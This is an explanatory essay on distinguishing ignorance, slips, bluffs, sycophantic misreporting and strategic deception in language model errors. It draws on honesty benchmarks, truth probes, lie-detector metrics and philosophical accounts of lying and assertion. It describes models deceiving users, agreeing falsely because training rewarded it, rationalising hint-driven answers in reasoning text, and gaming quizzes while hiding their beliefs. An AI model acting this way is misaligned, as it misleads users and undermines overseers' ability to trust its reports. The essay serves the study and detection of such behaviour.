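# Telling ignorance apart from dishonesty in language model errors

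## One false sentence, several possible causes

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which sometimes state falsehoods, often out of ignorance. In other cases, the false statement contradicts information that the same model holds and uses elsewhere, and in some experiments models have written falsehoods apparently to mislead someone. The false sentence can read the same in every case. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, want to tell these cases apart because they need different remedies. More training data, for example, may fix ignorance without reducing dishonesty.

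Suppose someone asks a model for the 2020 US poverty rate, and the model answers "4.8%". *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the true figure as 11.4%. The wrong answer could have at least four causes.

The model may never have learned the figure. Perhaps its training text hardly mentioned it, and 4.8% is the sort of number that tends to follow the words "poverty rate". The error would then be due to ignorance, because the model has no correct answer it could have given instead.

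Another model has learned the figure but still gets the original question wrong. It answers 4.8, but when asked how many Americans in a hundred were poor in 2020, it correctly answers 11.4. This is an error despite knowledge, a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly under other ordinary wordings. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) calls such an error a "semantic illusion", after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

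The model may also bluff by answering 4.8%, in the same flat tone it would use for the boiling point of water, even though its internal state indicates that it lacks the figure.

The model may instead be drafting a press statement for a government that wants its record to look good. It has the correct figure, 11.4%, available but writes 4.8%, because readers who believe the lower number will think better of the government. This is strategic deception, in which a model misreports or otherwise misleads in order to give someone a false belief that serves a further outcome.

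A model misreports when its statement contradicts what it otherwise represents as true, even if it has no plan to deceive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model might lack accurate information. It might be pursuing an objective that the user's false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. Or it might have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user anyway, because its training rewarded agreement. This last explanation involves misreporting, but it doesn't require the model to want the user to be wrong.

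Shi and colleagues call a falsehood strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the listener as a way to advance that objective, and selects its output on that basis. The sentence about the supplement shows none of this. They judge whether a statement was strategic by which explanation of it has the best support, so the evidence must come from outside the statement.

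### Belief, statement and truth

Ren and colleagues, whose benchmark compares a model's answers with and without a reason to misreport, use a notation that separates inaccuracy from dishonesty. T is the truth, S is the model's statement, and B is its belief, which here means only the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. A model is inaccurate when B differs from T, and it misreports, or is dishonest, when S differs from B. Here are the possible combinations for the poverty question, where T is 11.4%.

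| Belief (B) | Statement (S) | Accurate? | Honest? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | yes | yes | a correct answer |
| 11.4% | 4.8% | yes | no | a false statement that contradicts a true belief |
| 4.8% | 4.8% | no | yes | a sincere mistake |
| 4.8% | 11.4% | no | no | a true statement by a speaker who believes it false |
| 4.8% | 20% | no | no | a false statement that contradicts a false belief |
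| none | 4.8% | undefined | undefined | a guess or a bluff |

A speaker can say something true while believing it is false, and this matters for testing. Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, describes a system that believes the Earth is flat but says it is round to do better on science quizzes. Any test that marks only correctness will give this system full marks. On a yes-or-no question, a speaker who denies a false belief always says something true.

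Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no system can be truthful about everything, because none knows everything, but any system with beliefs can report them honestly. They also prove that in suitable environments, if an agent is capable enough and well enough placed to work out the answer, its best guesses are always right, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. People may confuse honesty with truthfulness partly because the more a model knows, the less often its honest answers are false.

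A bluff fits the scheme badly, because the model has no settled B for S to contradict. Ren and colleagues record "no belief" when a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, and they do not count its statement as a lie. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, by contrast, count a bluff as a clear failure of honesty. Their definition, drawn from the *Analects* of Confucius, requires a model to answer the questions it can answer and admit when it cannot. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, found several competing definitions in use and settled on one that requires a model to recognise what it does and does not know and to express what it knows faithfully.

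Friedl and colleagues, by contrast, formally define an honest answer as the value that the agent considers most probable. Suppose a model considers twenty poverty rates possible and gives 4.8% a 9% chance, more than any other. By this definition, it answers honestly when it states 4.8% without expressing any doubt.

One solution is to treat a bluff as a misreport about the model itself. B is then "I do not have this figure", and the confident tone conveys the opposite. Shi and colleagues' scheme allows for this because it lists claims about a model's own certainty separately from claims about the world. But a test that compares only the figures will not detect the bluff.

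Slips raise the separate question of how firm an answer must be before it counts as a belief. Ren and colleagues repeat a neutral question and credit the model with a belief only if the answers agree. Kim and colleagues conclude that a model can access a piece of knowledge if it answers correctly even once, under any rewording, instruction or sampling setting that adds no hint. They tried 30 rewordings per question. For the median question that they classed as a semantic illusion, the models Gemma and Llama answered 17% and 13% of the rewordings correctly. Whether a model counts as knowing the answer therefore depends partly on the standard used, since by Ren and colleagues' stricter one, a model with these results has no belief about the matter, or perhaps a false one.

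It also matters when B is assessed. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) defines an honesty failure as a conflict between an explicit claim and the judgment the model holds when it makes its final claim, after any changes of mind. A model that slips may judge the answer to be 4.8% at that moment, and if so, it has reported its judgment faithfully. If the model's other answers agree with each other, the slip still counts as misreporting under the wider definition, but as an innocent case.

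The notation does not capture deception by a speaker who says only what is true and what it believes, but misleads through framing or omission. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that every one tested outright fabrication, 18% tested omission and only three touched on misleading truths. So most measurements of "deception" concern cases where S is false, and a model that deceives by carefully selecting true statements would pass them.

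### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, then to behave as a useful assistant, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The basic generating loop does not check a sentence against the model's own knowledge before outputting it.

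To produce each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. If the model has a belief it doesn't state, the activations are the best place to look for it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label such as "true" or "false" from the activations alone. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe a closely related method. They show a model a set of statements, ask how truthful each one is, and record the activations at the last token of the prompt. Then they find the single direction along which the activations of paired examples differ most. To score a new text, they multiply its activations by that direction, entry by entry, and add up the results. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough.

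Zou and colleagues mostly find their direction without labels, whereas an ordinary probe learns from labeled examples. Either way, a good score shows only that the activations correlate with the label. To show that the model uses the direction, an experimenter has to alter the activations and see whether the output changes. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, says that such readings can sometimes establish what a system assesses to be true. Where they cannot, it describes honesty as "operationally undefined".

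Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. This text is more output from the same process, not a transcript of the model's thinking. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions models that presented a logical argument for an answer they had actually chosen because of a hint in the question.

A model may also say something false because it is voicing a character, or persona. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a model learns many characters from its training text, and later training shifts weight towards one of them, the helpful assistant, while the rest remain available. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was playing an engineer and, when asked, replied that it was a language model but also an engineer. When the experimenters altered its activations to push it away from the assistant character, it denied being a language model.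 That denial is false of the model but might be correct for the character. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* deals with fiction and role-play by counting a conflict as a failure only where the situation requires faithful communication, which is sensible, though someone still has to judge which situations those are.

Researchers use pressure prompts and model organisms to provoke the behaviour they want to study. A pressure prompt, such as the request for a flattering press statement, gives a model a reason to state something false. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show a bad behaviour, much as medical researchers give mice a disease to test treatments.

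### Scores for lie detectors

A lie detector for language models, such as a probe, usually gives each reply a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. Suppose four lies score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four honest replies score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, which gives an AUROC of 13/16, or about 0.81. The AUROC (named for the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms) is the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest reply. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect one scores 1.

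Someone has to choose a cut-off before acting on the scores. At 0.5, the detector catches three of the four lies and clears three of the four honest replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two rates, here 75%. At 0.85, the detector catches one lie and clears every honest reply, so balanced accuracy falls to 62.5% while the AUROC stays at 0.81. A detector can therefore rank replies well and still perform badly at the cut-off its builders picked.

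Balanced accuracy averages the hit rates for honest replies and lies, so a detector can't score well by always choosing the more common class. If 95 replies in 100 are honest, a detector that calls every reply honest is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing between the two classes. Neither score reflects how rare lies are in ordinary use. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, a detector that correctly identifies 75% of honest replies and 75% of lies would wrongly flag about 250 honest replies and have a one in four chance of missing the lie.

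### Where the vocabulary comes from

The distinction between truthful and honest AI goes back to *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which argued for holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest one asserts what it believes. Oddly, the paper's definition of an AI "lie" doesn't mention belief. It covers falsehoods that are "actively selected for", so a falsehood that training rewarded could count as a lie regardless of what the model otherwise represents as true. Two years later, Zou and colleagues used the distinction to divide failures of truthfulness into capability failures, where the model expresses a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, where it does not convey the belief it has.

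"Hallucination" is a much looser term. Kim and colleagues report that it began in language processing as a term for text that was unfaithful to a source document, such as a summary with invented details. It then spread to nearly everything a model gets wrong. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) describes it as the dominant term in both academia and the media, and objects that in people the word means perceiving things that are not there. One error it discusses is a model's answer of 12 when asked for twice the derivative of 3x² (it should be 12x), which looks more like botched algebra than a missing fact. *LLM Lies* (2023) goes furthest in merging the categories. Its formal definition counts any response outside the set of true facts as a hallucination, and its title calls these responses lies. Scoring methods also tend to merge the categories. *Do Large Language Models Know What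 They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that the standard method checks whether an answer is correct but ignores whether the model signalled any doubt.

Some researchers have tried again to separate the kinds of error that "hallucination" covers. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated cases where the model does not hold the correct answer from cases where it holds the answer but errs anyway. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) narrowed the second group to errors the model makes with high certainty. Usage of the word has been slow to change. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Twenty-three agreed that hallucination should be distinguished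 from expressed uncertainty, but four said their own work had done so.

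## What philosophers require for assertion, lying and bullshit

Philosophers have been trying to define lying since Augustine, and several of the errors in the poverty example count as lies under some definitions but not others. Much of the disagreement is about whether a liar must intend to deceive. According to James Mahon's survey *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), the most widely accepted definition is that a liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

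A lie can be a true statement under the traditional definition. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, so he has lied under that definition, even though the comrade happens to be there. Evans's flat-Earth system is harder to classify. It believes the Earth is flat, but on quizzes it says the Earth is round. It may say this only to get good marks, and its examiners already believe the Earth is round, so it may not intend to deceive them.

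The model drafting the government's press statement is the clearest liar among those that answer "4.8%", because it holds the correct figure and intends readers to accept another. The model that never learned the figure does not lie, because it doesn't believe its answer is false. The bluffing model doesn't lie either, because it has no figure and so doesn't believe 4.8% is wrong. The model that praises a supplement because training rewarded agreement states something it otherwise represents as false, but it has lied in the traditional sense only if it also intends the user to believe the claim.

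The traditional definition excludes some cases that a safety researcher would want to include. If the press statement had truthfully given the poverty rate for married couples and let readers take it for the national rate, nobody would have lied. Taken literally, the condition that a lie must be addressed to a person also rules out lies between AI agents, since a speaker cannot lie to something it believes is a robot. Some philosophers reject that condition.

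Deception, unlike lying, does not require a statement. A person can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. Deception does have to succeed, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. On one definition, deceivers need not believe that what they convey is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Michael, who does not know what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe. If the bridge is dangerous, Michael has deceived her. A bluffing model that set out to convince its user would be in the same position, deceiving without lying in the traditional sense.

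### Lying without trying to deceive

The main challenge to the traditional definition comes from bald-faced lies, which are falsehoods told to people who already know the truth. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Carson, a student who cheated on an exam tells the dean that he didn't. The student thinks the dean knows he is guilty and doesn't expect to convince him, but he knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. Many people would call his denial a lie. If they are right, lying does not require an intention to deceive.

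A model could do something similar. Suppose a user pastes the official poverty figure of 11.4% into the conversation, and the model, following its operator's instructions, still answers 4.8%. That answer has no chance of misleading this user.

Carson's own definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. It says that a speaker lies by making a false statement they don't believe in a setting where the speaker thereby warrants its truth, meaning that they promise it is true. Don Fallis proposed in 2009 that people lie when they state what they believe to be false while believing that the conversational norm "Do not make statements that you believe to be false" is in force. Fiction and jokes suspend the norm, so novelists don't lie. But this definition wrongly counts some irony as lying. Mark Antony calls Brutus an honourable man while the norm applies, yet he means the crowd to understand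 the opposite. Fallis therefore revised the definition in 2012 to require that the speaker intend to communicate something false.

Roy Sorensen defines lying more briefly, as asserting what one does not believe. Andreas Stokke requires the speaker to propose something they believe to be false as common ground, the set of things that everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes. The student is lying by Stokke's definition, because he wants himself and the dean to proceed as if he had not cheated.

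It is less clear that Carson's definition covers his own example of the student. He says that two cynical negotiators who expect each other to misstate their final offers do not warrant what they say, and so do not lie. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same reasoning seems to imply that the student does not lie either, because the student believes that the dean already knows. Fallis's *Lying and Deception* (2010) mentions that defenders of the traditional definition could accept that bald-faced lies are lies and still argue that their definition might capture the kind of lie that mainly interests philosophers.

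Dropping the requirement that a liar intend to deceive matters more for models than for people, because intent is the hardest part of lying to establish in a model. Without that requirement, the flattering claim about the supplement is a lie under Carson's definition and Fallis's 2009 definition. A bluff is a lie for Carson and Sorensen, who require only that the speaker lack belief in the statement, but not for Fallis or Stokke, who require the speaker to believe it is false.

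A definition of lying that doesn't require an intention could also count an innocent slip as a lie. If "belief" means the answer a model usually gives, then a model that usually answers 11.4% and once answers 4.8% has stated something it believes to be false. To avoid this, either the definition needs an intention, perhaps the one in Fallis's revised version, or "belief" has to mean what the model judges to be true when it answers.

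### What a speaker may assert

Several of these definitions depend on assertion, which means claiming that something is true. One way to explain assertion is by the rule that governs it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed the knowledge norm, which permits you to assert something only if you know it. The belief norm is weaker and permits you to assert whatever you believe. The justification norm falls between them and requires good grounds for what you assert.

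Lotteries provide one argument for the knowledge norm. If someone holds one ticket among a million and nobody has seen the result, it seems wrong to tell them flatly, "Your ticket did not win." The statement is almost certainly true, and the speaker may well believe it, but the speaker does not know it. People also respond to assertions by asking "How do you know?", which would be odd if speakers were not expected to know what they assert. Critics reply that people also ask "Are you sure?", yet few conclude from this that assertion requires certainty.

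The knowledge norm may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes a cat owner who says "I have a cat at home", not knowing that thieves have just taken the cat. The statement is false, so the owner did not know it, yet it seems perfectly proper to say. Keith DeRose answers that the owner broke the norm but has an excuse, because the owner reasonably thought they were following it.

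Early experiments on ordinary speakers favoured the knowledge norm, but later results fit the justification norm best. In a 2013 study by John Turri, participants read about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and most said that she should not tell her guest she owns one. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel removed a hint that the inventory was unreliable and asked whether her statement was permissible, and most participants said it was. In 2021 Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann found that participants had taken "should" to mean what would best serve Maria's aims, not what the rules of assertion allow. Markus Kneer found that people do not consider a hunch sufficient grounds for an assertion, which counts against the belief norm.

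Under these norms, a language model can be at fault without lying. The model that g

ives 4.8% a 9% chance, more than any other figure, and states it without any sign of doubt is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition. But it breaks the knowledge norm, and would do so even if the guess were right. It also breaks the justification norm, since a 9% chance is poor grounds for a flat statement. A model that repeats a wrong figure it learned from an apparently reliable source also asserts something it does not know, but it has the cat owner's excuse. The first model's bluff is worse than this sincere mistake because the bluffing model's own state indicates that it does not know the answer.

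The table compares these standards, assuming for now that a model can believe, intend and assert.

| What the model does | Lie on the traditional view? | Lie for Carson? | Lie for Fallis (2009)? | Knowledge norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a wrong figure it believes | no | no | no | broken, perhaps excusably |
| Bluffs and gets it wrong | no | yes | no | broken |
| Guesses and happens to be right | no | no, because the statement is true | no | broken |
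| Slips, though it usually answers correctly | no | depends on what "belief" means | depends on what "belief" means | broken |
| Agrees with a false claim, with no aim to mislead | no | yes | yes | broken |
| Writes the false press statement to mislead readers | yes | yes | yes | broken |
| Misleads with a truth it knows | no | no | no | kept |

The justification norm also permits some statements that would count as dishonest if we only compared them with the speaker's beliefs. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a teacher named Stella firmly believes in creationism but tells her class that humans evolved from an earlier species, because she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it. A model that reports the figure in a document, even though its own answers keep favouring a different one, would resemble Stella, and many users would want it to report the document's figure.

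Commitment accounts explain assertion by the responsibilities a speaker takes on. C. S. Peirce held that people who assert something accept a penalty if it proves false and they have no good excuse. Robert Brandom emphasises that they must defend the claim against reasonable challenges and that they license others to rely on it. These accounts depend less on the speaker's mental state, which makes them attractive for judging machines. They also raise the question of what a chatbot could lose by being wrong.

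### Bullshit

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes speech that is neither honest nor a lie. A liar cares what the truth is, if only to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it and may even say something true. In the passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. A typical case is a student trying to sound as if he has done the reading.

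In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. They point out that its makers built it to produce convincing text by predicting words, not to represent the world. They argue that lying and hallucinating both involve some concern with how things are, so neither word fits a system that has none. They apply the label to true output as well as false, because the same process produces both.

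"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech produced without concern for truth and without any intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. Hard bullshit includes that intention. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and suggests more tentatively that it may produce hard bullshit, if being designed to seem concerned with truth amounts to having an intention.

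*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that this misapplies Frankfurt's concept to something that is not an agent. The objection works against hard bullshit, which requires a speaker with an agenda, but it is much weaker against soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for the truth. However, that requirement is so weak that a program stringing words together at random would also produce soft bullshit.

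A better reply is to question the premise about design. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no function beyond producing probable sentences, but that further training for correctness can give it the function of producing true ones. A model's indifference to truth is then a matter of degree that depends on how its developers trained it.

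Even if Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right, the label "bullshit" does little to distinguish one error from another, because it covers sincere mistakes, bluffs and correct answers alike. It fits the false press statement badly, since a model that avoids 11.4% because it is the true figure is not indifferent to the truth. The label works best for the bluff, where a model produces a plausible number it has no basis for.

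### Whether models assert anything

All of this assumes that a chatbot can make an assertion. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give several reasons to take that idea seriously. People use chatbots because their output is informative often enough. Chatbots also seem to ask, warn, pretend and state, and users don't mind a false sentence in a short story they requested. When someone challenges a claim, a chatbot will often defend it, explain its reasons or withdraw it, much as commitment accounts require of a speaker.

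One objection is that chatbots have no intentions. If ants happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would not be asserting it, because they did not mean to say anything. Paul Grice's influential analysis of meaning is more demanding. Applied to assertion, it requires the speaker to intend the hearer to form a belief, to recognise this intention, and to treat that recognition as part of the reason for believing. Whether models have any intentions is disputed. If they have none, they cannot lie on the traditional definition, or even make statements on a common account of what a statement is.

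Defenders of machine assertion can concede that machines do not strictly assert anything and still hold that their outputs do most of what assertions do. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, calls this "quasi-assertion". When an airport loudspeaker announces a gate change, passengers learn the same thing in the same way whether an employee or a computer produced the message. Perhaps passing on knowledge requires only that some informed state reliably causes the sentence, whether or not that state is a belief.

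Almotahari nevertheless rejects this defence. The argument is that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, and cooperation involves respect for what the other person is trying to find out. We owe such respect to anyone who shows it to us. Since we don't owe it to language models, they cannot be showing it to us, and so they are not making assertions. The weak point is the claim that we owe models no such respect, because someone who is unsure whether models can show respect has little reason to be sure that we owe them none.

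In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Pretrained models without further training fail the first requirement. Models trained for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn conclude that these models cannot be sanctioned.

According to Williams and Bayne, sanctioning requires that the audience keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to this, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Users can track a chatbot's reliability, and training on human ratings arguably makes the model sensitive to their judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a chatbot has interests that a bad reputation could harm. They compare it to a thermometer that has a button for reporting bad readings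 and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Nobody would say that the thermometer had been punished. Schlangen (2025) applies a similar test to commitments, holding that they exist only if breaking them can have consequences.

One compromise is that a chatbot speaks on behalf of a person or company, as a child does when her father sends her to the shop for flour. Williams and Bayne object that such cases normally involve an obvious person being spoken for, such as the father. Another compromise, in Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which the output means nothing literally but can still give people knowledge of the world. Williams and Bayne reject this too. They draw on how the capacity to assert develops to propose a category of "proto-assertion" for speakers at the edge of that capacity, and they place chatbots in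 this category.

If chatbots cannot assert, then they cannot lie under Sorensen's or Stokke's definition either. Researchers could still ask whether a model's output contradicts what the model otherwise represents as true, and a user could still act on a false figure. But the moral vocabulary of lying would no longer apply, because an accusation of lying implies that the speaker broke a rule that applied to it.

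### Moore's paradox as a test

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though the sentence could be true. Moore explained that a speaker who asserts something implies that they believe it, so the second half of the sentence conflicts with the act of asserting the first. Someone who merely reads the words aloud doesn't imply that they believe them, so the oddity disappears. The paradox can therefore test whether a model connects asserting with believing.

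Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran this test on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with downloadable weights from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families. They picked 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", from candidates that a language model had generated. They gave each statement three endings: the coherent "but that's okay", Moore's "but I don't believe that" and the contradictory "but it isn't". The models had to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely said each sentence and judge whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentence most often, then Moore's sentence, then the contradiction, which is also how people rank them.

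Rewording the sentence, or inserting other material between its halves, did not make any model family accept it more often, so the models were not simply reacting to a familiar string of words. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a worksheet sentence aloud and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. Acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, so the classroom setting alone does not explain the effect.

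The experimenters then asked whether the models reached these judgments by reasoning about what a speaker would say. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation in which a listener works backwards from a sentence to the speaker's situation:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(speaker says the sentence | situation)

After hearing a sentence, a listener should consider a situation more likely the more likely it was beforehand, and the more likely a speaker in it would be to say that sentence. Suppose it is raining but Robin has no evidence about the weather and no belief about it. Moore's sentence is then literally true, but Robin would not say it because Robin has no grounds for the first half. A listener who reasons about Robin should therefore rule this situation out and keep the one in which Robin is reading aloud.

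To apply this, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and gave Robin four possible sentences: the plain statement, its denial, a statement that Robin doesn't know whether it is true, and Moore's sentence. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each situation. Separately, it rated how likely each situation was, given the sentence. If a model interprets sentences by reasoning about speakers, the two sets of ratings should match.

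In most models' answers, speakers follow the belief norm. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot believe it. Nearly all the models predicted that Robin would say the skywalk is not safe. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models, along with Haiku, also predicted that Robin would not say "It is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when given that sentence, most of the same models treated it as a sign that Robin might be in this situation.

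Such mismatches were common. The experimenters measured how often a model, as listener, treated a situation as possible even though its own answers ruled out Robin saying Moore's sentence in that situation. Without reasoning, the rate was between 2% and 34%, depending on the model family. With reasoning, it rose in every family, to between 27% and 58%. The reasoning text suggests an explanation, since Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of it. The experimenters conclude that the models have learned that such sentences are odd, but do not work this out from what assertion requires of a speaker. They treat the reasoning text as supporting evidence only, because it may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

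The experiment tested how models judge Robin's statements, not whether a model's own statements match its beliefs. A model could judge all of Robin's statements correctly and still misreport what it represents as true.

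## Whether a model has the beliefs and intentions that lying needs

Most definitions of lying require the speaker to believe that the statement is false, and the traditional one adds an intention to deceive. Some researchers deny that a language model could have beliefs. In 2022 Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model only works out which words tend to follow which others, so its inner workings cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about making a profit, but she needs beliefs about companies to do so. Keeping track of what is true could likewise help a model predict text, so whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein also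 reject the objection that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

### What would count as a belief

One approach is to infer beliefs from behaviour. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. If we know what an agent wants and what it does, we can often work out what it believes. This works fairly well for animals, because we know that they want food, safety and mates. It is much harder for a chatbot, because nobody is sure what it wants, if anything, and nearly all it does is make statements. We can tell that a thief doesn't believe his own claim that a safe is empty if he comes back that night with a drill. But when a chatbot contradicts itself,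 we have only two statements to go on, and it isn't obvious which one it believes.

*Tall Tales at Different Scales* also defines belief by behaviour. It reports that models have more consistent beliefs when more computing power goes into training them or producing their answers.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for beliefs in a model's internal states instead. Researchers can read and alter every number in the network. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this method is less suited to a model, which can't collect winnings and may have no preference for them. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions, shown here for a model that believes the 2020 US poverty rate was 11.4%.

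| Condition | What it requires | In the poverty example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state matches the facts on questions where the model should know the answer | It marks 11.4% as true, along with other well-documented figures |
| Coherence | The state stays consistent when a sentence is reworded, negated or combined with others | It marks "The rate was not 11.4%" as false |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works across subjects | The same reading works for capital cities and chemistry |
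| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write | Altering the state changes the model's estimate of how many people in a typical town were poor |

Earlier experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that none of these conditions is enough alone. They rebuilt, for the model LLaMA 30B, probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on true and false statements. The probes were right about 82% of the time on scientific statements, a subject left out of their training. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated these statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%.

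The probes had apparently learned a property that coincides with truth in simple positive sentences. More varied training data would help, but researchers can train such probes only on statements whose truth they are sure of. Many other properties coincide with truth in those statements. A probe could pick out what is true and easy to check online, or what most Westerners believe, and still score very well.

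Coherence alone fails for a similar reason. A method called contrast-consistent search takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, gives each a score p between 0 and 1, and trains the probe to make this quantity small, without any labels:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to about 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes made both terms small, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The probe at the model's last layer had mostly learned to detect negations, giving an average score of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to statements with one.

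Even an accurate and coherent reading might not be the model's belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster can make excellent predictions by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes those predictions nor buys shares based on them. The condition of use rules out such cases, but it is hard to test because it isn't always clear how the output should change when an experimenter alters the state. For example, a model that aims to inform people and a model that aims to mislead them would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

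### Facts may be easier to find than intentions

These failures do not show that models lack beliefs, and the case for beliefs is strongest for plain facts. A network may well hold "Paris is in France" as a simple internal state that it uses wherever the fact matters. Other judgments, such as whether a safeguard is adequate, are less likely to work this way. The model probably works them out on the spot from many considerations, and there may be no stored answer to look up.

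Intentions may be even harder to identify than beliefs. Smith and colleagues compare them to a chess program's habit of often playing discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can plan around this habit, but the program need not represent discovered attacks internally, because a general search through possible moves can produce each one. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work exactly this way. Still, a model might deceive people systematically without any single internal state that a probe could identify as its intention to deceive. Researchers could then perhaps tell that a statement contradicts one of the model's factual beliefs, but not why the model made it.

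### Reflexes and plans

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that no such examples yet exist for strategic deception. They identify three obstacles to collecting them, one of which is that a model's reflexive response can look like a planned one.

Deception can be graded on a scale adapted from research on animal behaviour. A stick insect deceives predators because its body looks like a twig, and it can't stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, and then plays in the garden, is responding to its situation, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. Of the three, only a poker player's bluff is strategic. She bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, and she would play differently if she expected the opponent to call.

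The dog's owner could test this by looking openly sceptical. If the dog whines just the same, it is probably following a habit. Such tests are easier to run on language models, because an experimenter can repeat a conversation with only one detail changed.

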